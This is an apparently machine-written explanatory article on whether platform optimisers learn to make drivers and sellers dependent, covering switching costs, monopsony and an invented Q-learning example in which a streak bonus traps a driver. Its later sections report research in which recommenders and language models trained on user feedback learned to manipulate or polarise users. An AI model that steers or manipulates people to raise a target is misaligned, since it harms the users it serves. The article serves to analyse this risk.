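# Platform algorithms that learn to make workers and sellers dependent

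## What does it mean for an algorithm to make suppliers dependent?

Ride-hailing, delivery, retail and content companies use software to decide who gets which job, which product or video appears first, and how much each piece of work pays. The software often adjusts these choices to raise a number the company tracks, such as completed trips, profit or the share of drivers still active next month. Economists and sociologists have studied how these companies hold on to the people who work and sell through them. A newer question is whether software instructed only to raise such a number could by itself make those people dependent on the platform.

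Take a driver who has time for about forty trips a week and usually does twenty-four of them through Uber and sixteen through Lyft, its American rival. Uber offers her a Quest, a bonus that pays out only if she reaches a target within a set period (a threshold incentive). The Uber's *Driver Promotions* page gives the example of $40 extra for forty trips in a week. Thirty-nine trips earn nothing extra, so a single trip on Lyft costs her the whole $40, and Lyft would have to pay $2.50 more on each of her sixteen trips to make up for it. She moves everything to Uber. After two months of similar offers she deletes the Lyft app. (Uber has since changed the target: Giles (2024), in *Quest Goals*, announced that Quests would count earnings instead of trips. Money earned on Lyft still does nothing for the total.)

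Not every driver reacts this way. In *How Uber and Lyft Keep Drivers From Switching Platforms*, Avedian describes Uber's back-to-back weekday and weekend Quests in Los Angeles as an attempt to lock drivers down, but still describes switching between the two apps in the gaps between bonuses.

The first driver is dependent on Uber only if she would find it hard to leave. If Lyft still has her account and as many riders as before, she is exclusive to Uber but hardly dependent on it, because she can be back on Lyft within the hour and lose only one week's $40.

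### Dependence as the loss from leaving

Uber is a two-sided platform, a business that brings two groups together (here riders and drivers) and sets terms for both. Its take rate is the share of the rider's payment that it keeps. Drivers are suppliers, as are couriers, freelancers, shops that sell through an online marketplace, and people who make videos for a content site. Multi-homing, which means working through several platforms at once, is common. In *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy*, Allon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied one New York ride-hailing company's records from 2016 and 2017 and found that about two-thirds of its drivers multi-homed more often than not.

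A supplier's loss from leaving depends on two further things, her outside option and her switching cost. The outside option is the most she could earn after leaving, whether on a rival app or in an ordinary job. The switching cost is what she must pay or give up to move. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to her current seller and would have to make it again with a new one. His example is an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. Klemperer wrote about buyers, but the idea also applies to people who sell their work. A driver's rating history is an investment of this kind, and a half-completed Quest works much like accumulated air miles.

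Dependence is then the total loss from leaving, over whatever period one chooses to count:

D = n × (w − o) + s

Here w is the platform's weekly value to the supplier after expenses, o is the weekly value of the outside option, s is the one-off switching cost and n is the number of weeks. The figures below are invented and cover twelve weeks.

| Driver | Hours a week | w | o | s | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
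| Has a nearly equal offer elsewhere | 40 | $800 | $760 | $100 | $580 |
| Has poor alternatives and a bonus to lose | 40 | $800 | $500 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Can work only while the children are at school, and finds no other job with those hours | 15 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $3,600 |

Hours worked are a poor guide to a driver's dependence. The two full-time drivers work the same hours for the same money, but one would lose about seven times as much as the other by leaving. The part-timer would lose over six times as much as the full-timer with the good offer.

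By the same arithmetic, the platform could cut pay by about $48 a week for the full-timer with the good offer, and about $333 for the one with poor alternatives, before leaving became the better choice. If most of a platform's suppliers are like the second driver, it can pay less without losing most of them. This ability is monopsony power, which economists measure by how much labour a firm loses when it alone lowers pay. The markdown is the gap between what a supplier's work is worth to the platform and what the platform pays, as a share of that worth.

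Lock-in is a narrower condition. Suppose a rival offers the driver with the $400 switching cost $820 a week, $20 more than she makes now. Over twelve weeks, moving would gain her $240 and cost her $400, so she stays with the platform that pays less. The result depends on n. Over a full year she would gain $1,040 and ought to move. Allon and colleagues estimate that drivers discount future earnings heavily, so even a modest switching cost would be enough to hold them. But their estimates come from choices drivers make within a single working day, and it is a guess that drivers are as impatient when deciding about months.

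D can also rise for quite different reasons. A report by Ipsos (2026), commissioned by Uber, cites an estimate that a typical Uber driver values the freedom to choose hours at about $150 a week. If every alternative has fixed shifts, that freedom alone adds $1,800 to a driver's twelve-week loss. The driver is then dependent because the platform supplies something drivers want and cannot easily get elsewhere, not because anyone has trapped them. Few people would object to an algorithm that made suppliers more dependent only by raising w. The worry is about algorithms that lower o or raise s, because neither change benefits the supplier.

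### Heavy use, satisfaction and loyalty

A worker can use a platform habitually and for long hours without depending on it. Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy*, interviewed 112 people who earned money on seven platforms in the Boston area. One of them, whom they call Maria, was driving forty hours a week for Uber. She also had a part-time hotel job with benefits and a growing list of cleaning clients on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and she preferred the cleaning. Her hours make her look dependent on Uber, but with this other work she could leave without much trouble. Much writing on gig work instead treats dependence as one end of a scale that runs through habit and long hours. *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* (Bachmann, 2025), for instance, moves from bonuses and slot-machine design to drivers who cannot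 walk away, as if these were a single process.

Satisfaction is no better as a stand-in for dependence, and the evidence on it is mixed. Schor and colleagues sorted their interviewees by how far they relied on platform income for basic expenses. The dependent quarter, which included 12 of the 17 ride-hailing drivers, were less satisfied than people earning extra money on the side. Fisher, Meijerink and Arets, in *Dual effects of economic dependence on platform workers’ work experiences*, surveyed 1,094 Dutch platform workers and found almost no relation between dependence and satisfaction (a correlation of 0.08), so a satisfied supplier may still be dependent. Dependent workers felt less free in their work, which went with lower satisfaction, but they also felt more attached to the platform, which went with higher satisfaction, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The Dutch sample includes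 cleaners, babysitters and shift workers but no ride-hailing drivers or couriers, and it dates from the pandemic year of 2021, so it cannot overturn Schor and colleagues' Boston result for drivers.

Neither study measures D exactly. Schor and colleagues would count a person who pays all her bills from Uber as dependent, even if she had an equally good job waiting and would lose little by leaving. The Dutch questionnaire comes closer because it covers alternatives, but its questions are about jobs outside the platform economy and the need to keep working through *a* platform, so someone who could move to a rival app tomorrow might still score high. A company gets power over a worker only from her dependence on that company, not from her dependence on gig work in general.

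Loyalty is also different from dependence, because a loyal supplier would stay even if they had nothing to lose by leaving. Fisher and colleagues make this distinction from the company's side, separating strategies that build commitment from strategies that retain workers by making them lose more if they leave. Both can produce the same retention rate, which matters a good deal when software is designed to raise that rate.

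A person's dependence can also change over time. In *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, Van Doorn (2024) argues that it shifts as people gain and lose other income, family support and obligations. The paper draws on five years of research with couriers and cleaners in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. A driver's D can double because her husband lost his job. Someone who sees only the platform's data would find her working more and quitting less, and might credit a new bonus scheme.

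### Three routes to dependence

An optimiser is a system that chooses pay, matches, rankings or bonuses to raise a measured target. It need not learn continuously. It may use a prediction model, which estimates from past records, say, the chance that a driver will stop working this week, and a separate rule that turns the estimate into an offer. A bandit experiment tries several bonuses on different drivers, measures which brings in the most trips, and shifts more drivers to that one while still trying the others now and then. In its basic form, it ignores how one offer affects the results of later ones. Reinforcement learning deals with chains of decisions, so it also counts the effects of this week's bonus in later weeks, usually multiplying them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each week of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a trip ten weeks away counts for about a third of a trip today.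 With a factor of 0, only the immediate result counts, and the optimiser is called myopic. An optimiser's horizon is how far ahead it counts results. A driver who deletes Lyft this month may supply more trips next month, and the horizon determines whether the optimiser counts that gain.

Suppliers can become dependent without any of this machinery, most plainly when managers choose that aim and build software to serve it. In 2017 a news site reported that Uber had run a secret programme, called "Hell" internally, to track Lyft's drivers. *Former Lyft Driver Sues Uber Over 'Hell' Tracking Program* (Zorthian, 2017) describes how, between 2014 and 2016, Uber reportedly used fake Lyft accounts to see the positions of nearby Lyft drivers. According to Engadget's *Uber's 'Hell' program tracked and targeted Lyft drivers* (2017), Lyft's unchanging driver ID numbers let Uber work out who drove for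 both companies, and Uber then sent those drivers more riders and paid them special bonuses for reaching a weekly number of rides. The lawsuit that followed alleged that, with fewer drivers on Lyft, its customers waited longer and its remaining drivers earned less. The original report rested on one anonymous source, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber used secret program to track Lyft drivers* noted, and Uber denied giving preference in assignments to drivers registered with both apps.

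Platforms can openly design rewards to retain workers. *Loyalty Programs in the Sharing Economy* (2018) works out mathematically which bonus schedules bring a platform the most revenue, and uses the result to explain why Uber and Lyft moved from sign-up bonuses to tiered rewards. For *Visible hands* (2024), Maffie interviewed 40 Uber drivers and surveyed 210 Uber and Lyft drivers about Uber Pro, Uber's tiered reward scheme. The scheme shields drivers who comply from low-value work, but only while they keep using Uber, so they give up more by driving for a competitor. Drivers in higher tiers gave between 3.5 and 12 percentage points more of their working time to Uber and less to Lyft. Some of that gap may exist because drivers who already prefer Uber find it easier to stay in a high tier.

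Clumsier attempts to keep drivers on a platform can backfire. Allon and colleagues simulated two policies with their model of New York drivers. A bonus for staying a full hour reduced switching to the rival, but a twenty-minute delay on logging off raised switching from nearly 70% to over 80%, because drivers left earlier to avoid getting stuck.

A platform's size can make suppliers dependent even without a retention scheme. A platform usually becomes more valuable to one side as more people join the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Decisions for Multisided Platforms*. Riders prefer the app with more cars and drivers prefer the app with more riders, so a small lead can keep growing. Klemperer calls this tipping, where a network that looks likely to succeed does so as a result. As the smaller app loses users, every driver's outside option gets worse, including that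 of drivers who never received a bonus. A better product, luck or cheap early fares could start the process.

In the remaining route, the one at issue here, dependence arises from optimisation. Suppose a company tells an optimiser to increase completed trips and lets it choose among many bonuses. Some of the bonuses happen to lead drivers to let their accounts on other platforms lapse. Those drivers then complete more trips, so the system offers those bonuses more often. The software does not need a concept of dependence to do this. Emergent capture is dependence that an optimiser creates in this way, because it raises the target, although nobody set it as a goal.

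Real cases will often be mixed. People invent the Quest, and software may decide who receives one and how many trips it requires. A reasonable test is why the offers that created the dependence were chosen. If the system would have chosen the same bonuses even if they had no effect on drivers' ties to other apps, the dependence was a side effect. If it chose them because weaker ties raised the measure it was set to maximize, and nobody had asked for weaker ties, it learned to create dependence.

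Evidence that a manager designed the dependence, or that it came with the platform's size, therefore cannot establish that an algorithm learned to create it. Proof that a manager's scheme worked shows that there was a way to create dependence for a learning system to find, but not that any system found it. Showing that suppliers are dependent and that the platform profits is not enough either, since both would be true in a city where one app had simply outgrown the other. The driver who deleted Lyft fits all three explanations. A manager may have set the threshold at forty trips to empty Lyft of drivers. Lyft may have had too few riders left to be worth opening. Or an optimiser may have tried thresholds of twenty, thirty and forty trips and settled on forty because drivers who got that offer stopped working elsewhere. Her weekly pay statements could look the same in each case. Telling the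 cases apart would require the company's own records of the target it gave the system, the offers it allowed, and what happened to the drivers who got different offers.

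## Why does a platform profit when its suppliers cannot easily leave?

A platform can pay a driver less once she has something to lose by leaving. This does not always raise its overall profit, because platforms that expect the saving may compete it away beforehand by offering drivers better terms to join. Much of the economics of lock-in is about how much of the saving a platform keeps after that competition.

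### A driver's pay over two periods

Suppose several identical platforms compete for a driver whose work brings a platform $20 in each of two periods. If she can move freely between them, competition pushes her pay up to $20 in each period, and she earns $40 in total.

Now suppose that switching platforms after the first period would cost her $6, perhaps because her rating does not transfer. A rival will still offer her up to $20 in the second period, but she would be left with only $14 after switching, so her current platform can keep her for $14, or a cent more, and make $6. All the platforms can foresee this, so they compete for that $6 while she is still new. This raises her first-period pay to $26, and her total over the two periods is again $40.

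*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the same model for customers, who first pay less than cost and later pay more than cost by the same amount. The customers don't need to look ahead, as long as the firms do. Likewise, the driver could take the highest first offer without considering the second period and still get the extra $6. Her second-period pay alone is therefore poor evidence that she has lost out overall.

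Her total pay changes if the switching cost appears only after she has joined. Suppose the platform introduces a reward scheme between the two periods, so that leaving means losing $6 of accumulated status. No platform bid for that $6 in advance, so she gets $20 in the first period and $14 in the second.

| Case | First-period pay | Second-period pay | Driver's total | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
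| No switching cost | $20 | $20 | $40 | $0 |
| $6 cost, and platforms bid for it in advance | $26 | $14 | $40 | $0 |
| $6 cost that nobody foresaw | $20 | $14 | $34 | $6 |
| $6 cost that platforms foresaw but competed for with advertising | $20 | $14 | $34 | $0 |

Emergent capture, in which an optimiser makes leaving harder without anyone having planned it, would belong in the third row, because the company would have had no reason to pay drivers extra for it when they signed up. Later recruits might get better offers, because once companies know what a captive driver is worth, they have a reason to compete for new ones.

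Even when platforms foresee the gain, drivers may not receive all of it. A very generous joining offer attracts people who take the money and leave, so platforms can only offer so much. The number of rivals also matters. In a two-firm model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, anyone leaving one firm can only go to the other, so that firm does not have to offer its best terms. With three or more firms, at least two compete for each person who leaves, and they bid the profit away. A driver in a city with only Uber and Lyft is closer to the two-firm case.

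A platform that has to offer everyone the same rate must compromise between paying little to drivers who are stuck and paying enough to attract new ones. A platform with many established drivers has more to lose from a higher rate, so it tends to pay less, which makes it fairly easy for a small rival to recruit newcomers. To grow large, the rival would also need to win over established drivers, which is much harder. Software that makes each driver a separate offer removes the need to compromise but does not necessarily raise profits. In the two-firm model, firms that can charge old and new customers different prices earn less than firms that cannot, though still more than they would with no switching costs.

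Klemperer concluded that switching costs raise firms' profits in most models, but acknowledged that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. Firms can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality as well as high prices, so a platform could also collect its $6 by giving a driver longer pick-ups or worse jobs at the same rate of pay.

### Hold-up

The driver's $6 might come from a rating she built up as she worked or from something she bought. For example, she might lease a larger car because one platform offers premium rides that require it. If no other platform offers such rides, the first can cut her rate once she has signed the lease, which economists call hold-up.

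*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard example. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out to another $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500 a day. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The printer will accept because the other publisher would pay less, and will lose almost $2,000 a day on the investment.

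Dozens of publishers may have wanted the press before the printer chose this publisher, but that competition does not protect the printer later. In a passage that Farrell and Klemperer quote, Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" and explained that whoever wins an open contest then has an advantage over the losers, because the relationship now involves assets specific to it.

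In principle the publisher could compensate the printer in advance, as the platforms did with the $26. But hold-up can also destroy value because, as Klein and colleagues point out, people who fear it invest less in anything that ties them to one buyer. The driver may keep her small car, and then she earns no premium fares for the platform to take a commission on.

A long-term contract can help, although it cannot cover every contingency and going to court is expensive. The fear of losing future business also restrains the stronger party, but this restraint is probably weak on a platform where every driver sees different offers, because newcomers cannot easily find out how the company treated earlier drivers. The printer can threaten to pull out his press, which would stop the newspaper, but one driver among thousands has no such threat to make.

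### How far pay falls when drivers differ

In the two-period example, every driver has the same $6 switching cost, so the platform can cut pay to $14 and lose nobody. In reality, some drivers would leave over a fifty-cent cut and others would accept a much larger one. Each further cut loses a few more drivers, so the platform has to decide how far to cut pay.

The platform's decision depends on its monopsony power. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) expresses this power as the firm-specific elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which work supplied to a platform rises when that platform alone raises pay by 1%. A firm can have a low e even when there are many other employers. If e is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workforce. If e is infinite, a firm that cuts pay by any amount loses its whole workforce.

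Let v be what one driver's work brings in, w her pay, and L(w) the number of drivers who will work at that pay. The platform's profit is (v − w) × L(w). A small rise in w attracts more drivers, each worth v − w to the platform, but the platform must also pay more to everyone already there. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost are equal:

(v − w) × L′(w) = L(w)

Here L′(w) is the number of extra drivers per extra dollar of pay. By definition e = w × L′(w) / L(w), so the condition becomes v − w = w/e, which gives

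w = v × e/(1 + e)

and a markdown of (v − w)/v = 1/(1 + e). With v at $20:

| Elasticity e | Pay | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $13.33 | 33% |
| 4 | $16.00 | 20% |
| 9 | $18.00 | 10% |
| Infinite | $20.00 | 0% |

The row for e = 4 is easy to check. A platform with 100 drivers at $16 could raise pay by 1%, or 16 cents, which would cost it $16. Four more drivers would join, each worth $4, which brings in the same $16. There is nothing to gain from going higher. (Most estimates for ordinary employers lie between 1 and 4, according to Caldwell and colleagues.)

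Their theory also suggests why deleting an app could matter. People choose only among the jobs they consider, and each additional employer they consider tends to make them more sensitive to pay at their current one. A driver who no longer thinks about Lyft therefore tends to be less sensitive to Uber's pay. If enough drivers stopped considering Lyft that Uber's e fell from 4 to 2, Uber's most profitable rate in this example would fall from $16 to $13.33, even if Lyft's offer had not changed.

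The formula holds only if pay is the firm's only tool and the supply of workers is its only constraint. A minimum wage can stop a firm from using its power. Better pay may also make people work harder, which would give the firm another reason to offer it. For these reasons, Caldwell and colleagues warn against inferring a markdown directly from an elasticity.

A ride-hailing company usually sets a fare and a commission instead of a wage, but much the same formula applies. Jack Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, writes a driver's hourly earnings as the fare for an hour of driving, times the share of it she keeps, times the fraction of her time she spends with a passenger. The most profitable share for the driver to keep turns out to contain the same factor, e/(1 + e). The formula for the fare does not contain e at all, so passengers get no discount when the company has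 more power over drivers. Cheaper rides would attract more passengers than the remaining drivers could quickly reach, and the longer waits would put people off again. The model leaves out competition from other platforms except through these elasticities, which it holds fixed. (Fisher infers an e of about 4.3 for Uber around 2017.)

### When suppliers have to be on every platform

The finding that passengers gain nothing applies to ride-hailing, where low pay means long waits. Other platforms may well take money from suppliers and spend it on customers. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a two-sided market as one where the volume of business depends on both the total the platform charges and how it divides that total between the two sides. The paper adds that an ordinary firm in a competitive industry has little room to change the division. Its workers leave if it lowers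 wages, and its customers leave if it raises prices. When workers cannot easily leave, there is more room to lower their pay.

A supplier can be in a weak position even if she already uses every platform and could leave any of them at no cost. Take two food-delivery apps with 1,000 households each, and suppose that no household uses both. A restaurant makes $2 a month from every household that can order from it. Being on the first app is worth $2,000 a month to the restaurant whether or not it is also on the second, because the second reaches different people. The restaurant is not choosing between them, so neither app has to undercut the other. Each can charge it close to $2,000. (If restaurants differ and all must pay the same fee, the app will charge what a monopolist would, and some restaurants will stay off it.)

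This is a competitive bottleneck. It disappears if every household installs both apps, because a restaurant can then reach everybody through either one. Joining the second app adds no customers, so the apps have to compete for restaurants by lowering their fees.

The apps do not necessarily keep the money. When an app has 100 restaurants, a household can be worth up to $200 a month in fees, so each app will spend heavily on discounts and free delivery to win it. In a 2016 passage that Belleflamme and Peitz quote, the German competition authority described this outcome as a monopoly price for the side that uses several platforms and a fairly low price for the side that uses only one. Suppliers can therefore still get a bad deal when platforms compete fiercely or all earn low profits.

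The argument applies better to restaurants, online shops and video-makers than to drivers. A restaurant can fill orders from two apps on the same evening, so if it drops one, it loses that app's sales. A driver can carry only one party at a time, so if she gets enough rides from one app, she loses little by ignoring the other.

### When lock-in helps suppliers

Platforms would not make some investments if suppliers could leave freely. Suppose a platform can spend $4 training a courier in the first period, which will raise the value of her work in the second period from $20 to $26. If she can leave freely, a rival will pay her the full $26 and the platform will get nothing back. It will train her only if she accepts $4 less at the start, which she may not be able to afford.

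With a switching cost of $4, the platform can keep her for $22 in the second period and recover its money. Her starting pay stays at $20, so she earns $42 altogether, $2 more than without the training. The same reasoning applies to an electric bike the platform buys for her. But it justifies a switching cost of only $4, because raising the cost to $10 would not produce any extra training.

Who needs protection also depends on who made the investment. In the printing press example, the printer paid for the machine, so the printer needs a contract that binds the publisher. Drivers mostly bring their own cars. By the logic of Klein and colleagues, protecting that investment would mean limiting the platform's freedom to cut drivers' pay, and making it harder for drivers to leave would make the investment less protected.

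The other defence of lock-in is that it can make firms compete harder. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, studied supermarket purchases of orange juice and margarine. They looked for households that switched to a brand on sale and kept buying it after prices returned to normal. From this they estimated that changing brands cost a household the equivalent of 15% to 60% of the price. In their simulation of competing firms, prices were lower with these switching costs than without them, but they did not observe this effect in shops.

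Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that it is fairly general for switching costs to lower prices when those costs are small. Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, explained why. A switching cost lets the customer's current seller charge more and forces the rival to charge less. Between evenly matched sellers, these two effects nearly cancel. But a sale today also makes the next sale easier, so sellers who look ahead both cut their prices to win today's sale.

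The figures below apply Cabral's formulas to a case in which both sellers would charge 50 if switching were free. Switching sellers costs 30, and 60% of customers stay with their current seller in each period. The first column shows the sellers' discount factor.

| Discount factor | Current seller's price | Rival's price | Average price paid | Average including switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
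| 0 | 60 | 40 | 52 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 22 | 34 | 46 |

Myopic sellers charge slightly more on average than they would without the switching cost, and patient ones charge much less. But in every period four in ten customers pay 30 to switch, which adds 12 to the average customer's spending. With a factor of 0.5, customers therefore still spend more than the original 50 despite the lower prices. They are better off only in the last row.

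If we treat the price in these models as the commission a driver pays, a small switching cost could leave drivers better off where two patient platforms compete on nearly equal terms. None of these studies looked at workers, so this is only an analogy. But large switching costs raise the average price unless sellers are very patient, and smaller ones also raise it when the customer already strongly prefers one seller, unless the sellers are patient enough. In the basic model of Dubé and colleagues, switching costs also raise prices if the products are otherwise identical. They note that an influential earlier model, which found higher prices, had assumed that customers never switch after their first purchase. A modest weekly bonus in a city with two similar apps might meet the conditions for higher pay, but years of ratings on a dominant app probably would not. Neither would a switching cost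 that nobody expected, because these models assume that firms know about it when they compete.

A platform can have a reason to make leaving harder even where switching costs reduce profits for platforms as a group. Cabral shows that if only one of two evenly matched sellers creates a small switching cost, its long-run value rises and its rival's falls. If both create one, both earn less than if neither had, but each still does better by creating one, whatever the other does.

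## How could an optimiser learn to create dependence that nobody asked for?

A platform can profit by making it harder for suppliers to leave, but its software will not necessarily learn to do so. Whether it does depends largely on how far into the future it counts results and which results the company has set it to count. An invented example with one driver shows why.

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, a reward (a number that follows each action), the chances of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor, γ, for later rewards. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

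### One driver and a streak bonus

The driver is independent if she has a working account on a rival app, and dependent otherwise. Each week the optimiser makes her an offer, and its reward is the platform's profit from her that week.

| Driver's state | Offer | Profit this week | Her state next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Plain pay | $10 | Independent |
| Independent | Streak bonus | $6 | Dependent |
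| Independent | Low pay | $0 | Independent |
| Dependent | Plain pay | $10 | Dependent |
| Dependent | Low pay | $14 | Dependent |

The streak bonus gives the driver $4 extra for driving every day of the week. To earn it, she stops opening the rival app, and her account there lapses. She then accepts low pay, which is $4 below plain pay. While she can still drive for the rival, the platform earns nothing by offering low pay, because she spends the week with the rival instead.

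Plain pay for ever is worth 10 + 10γ + 10γ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − γ). One streak bonus followed by low pay is worth 6 + 14γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that the bonus is worth more when

6 + 8γ > 10

or in other words when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the bonus is worth $132 and plain pay $100. (A company that discounts money at 10% a year has a weekly factor of about 0.998, so if the software is short-sighted, the cause is its settings and not the company's finances.)

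No term in the reward mentions dependence, and the two states could just as well be called 1 and 2.

Nobody has to give the software this table, either. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. After each week, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards that week's profit plus γ times the best estimate for the new state. At first the bonus looks worse than plain pay, because it brings in $6 instead of $10. But the system sometimes tries actions at random, and eventually it tries low pay on a driver who has taken the bonus, and gets $14. This raises the estimate for the dependent state, and the next time the system offers the bonus, the bonus's estimate rises by part of that increase. At γ = 0.9, the estimate for the bonus settles at $132.

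With γ at 0, the system would never offer the bonus, but it would still cut the pay of any driver who had become dependent for some other reason, since 14 is more than 10. A myopic optimiser can also create dependence by accident, for instance if the bonus brought in $11 in its first week. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with simulated users. A recommender trained for the long run drove their tastes to a single point, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree.

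A pricing experiment shows how much the discount factor can matter on its own. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to set prices against a scripted rival that copied its last price. Undercutting the rival raised the model's profit immediately but reduced it later. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the model's price ended at 1.01 with a discount factor of 0.9 and at 0.02 with a discount factor of 0.

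### How a retention target restores the long horizon

Suppose the company keeps γ at 0 but adds to the target a credit of c dollars for each driver who a model predicts will stay. The model predicts that this driver will stay after a streak bonus but not after plain pay. The bonus then scores 6 + c and plain pay scores 10, so the optimiser chooses the bonus whenever c is more than 4. If the model instead gives her a 90% chance of staying after the bonus and 60% after plain pay, c has to be more than 13.33, because the bonus earns only 0.3c more credit than plain pay.

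An analyst could easily justify a credit of that size. At γ = 0.9, the future profit from a driver who has just taken the bonus is worth $126 today, compared with $90 from a driver on plain pay. A careful estimate of the value of keeping her would be the difference, $36. The myopic optimiser would then behave much like the patient one, because its score would already include the analyst's estimate of future profit.

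Ride-hailing companies already do this over shorter periods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a deployed system that matches drivers to trips in batches. Matching alone would be short-sighted, so the system adds a learned value for the place where each trip ends, equal to the discounted income a driver can expect from there until the end of the day. The state includes only her location and the time, so whether she will still have a Lyft account next month cannot affect the result. Predicting which drivers will stay is also feasible. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) uses machine learning to model retention from Toronto's ride-hailing data.

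A company could also retain drivers by treating them better. Suppose a $5 raise would have led the model to predict the same chance that the driver stays. The raise scores 5 + c, a dollar less than the streak bonus, so the optimiser chooses the bonus. A driver who stays because the job has improved counts the same towards the target as one who stays because her alternative has lapsed.

### What the software needs in order to learn this

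An optimiser can discover the streak bonus on its own only if it has a signal that correlates with dependence, a way to change that signal, a target that rewards the change, and enough variation in its offers to reveal the connection.

Regular hours or a habit of accepting poor offers might serve as the signal, even without a record of the rival account. With no signal at all, the software would have to treat everyone alike, and low pay for everyone beats plain pay only if more than about 71% of drivers are already dependent. Learning systems can be good at finding weak signals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone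 else.

The software can make drivers dependent by offering the streak bonus. If it could choose only between plain pay and low pay, it could exploit drivers who were already dependent but could not make more drivers dependent. The software's target can be profit over a long enough period or, as above, a credit for retention.

The need for variation in what the software has tried is easy to overlook. Software that has never offered the bonus has no data on its effects, and training in a simulator fills that gap only if someone has built those effects in. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, point out that most simulators for training content recommenders treat the supply of content as fixed and ignore how recommendations change what creators decide to make.

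*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which means doing better with people as they are, from steering, which means moving people to where it is easier to do well. In the driver example, offering the streak bonus every week would be worth $60 at γ = 0.9 if it had no effect on the driver, which is $40 less than plain pay. Its effect on her adds $72, so the net gain of $32 over plain pay comes entirely from steering. A simulator with unchanging drivers would show only the $40 loss.

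Once every driver has had the bonus, new data come only from dependent drivers. Low pay is the most profitable offer for these drivers, so retraining on the new data doesn't change the policy.

Even when all these conditions hold, the software may not learn to create dependence. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between whether a system could learn to tamper with people's opinions and whether it does. Tampering is learnable if the system can change opinions and would gain by it. The system exploits it if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations been unable to change opinions. This is close to the test for emergent capture, which depends on why the system chose the offers that created the dependence. The streak bonus meets that test because a bonus that loses $4 would never be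 worth offering if it changed nothing.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a Q-learning system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to five kinds of simulated user. Seeing articles from the opposing side made these users keener on articles from their own side. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and it later gained more clicks from left-wing ones. It exploited every kind of user except the centrist. As with the platform's streak bonus, the system accepted a poor return for a while to get a better one later. The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows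 that a standard learner can find such an effect, but it isn't evidence of how real readers behave.

### Myopic learners that act as if they were patient

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to 0 does not always rule out this kind of investment, although it ought to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender that drives away readers with unpredictable tastes becomes more accurate without getting better at predicting what any reader likes. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues asked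 whether changing the training method, while keeping the target the same, could reveal a hidden incentive.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. It is therefore worthwhile when γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as for the streak bonus. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learners should have defected, and with an ordinary training method they almost always did.

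The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, learners often cooperated, although each was still training with γ at 0 and nobody had changed the rewards. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a learner could make one number easier to predict later by mispredicting another now.

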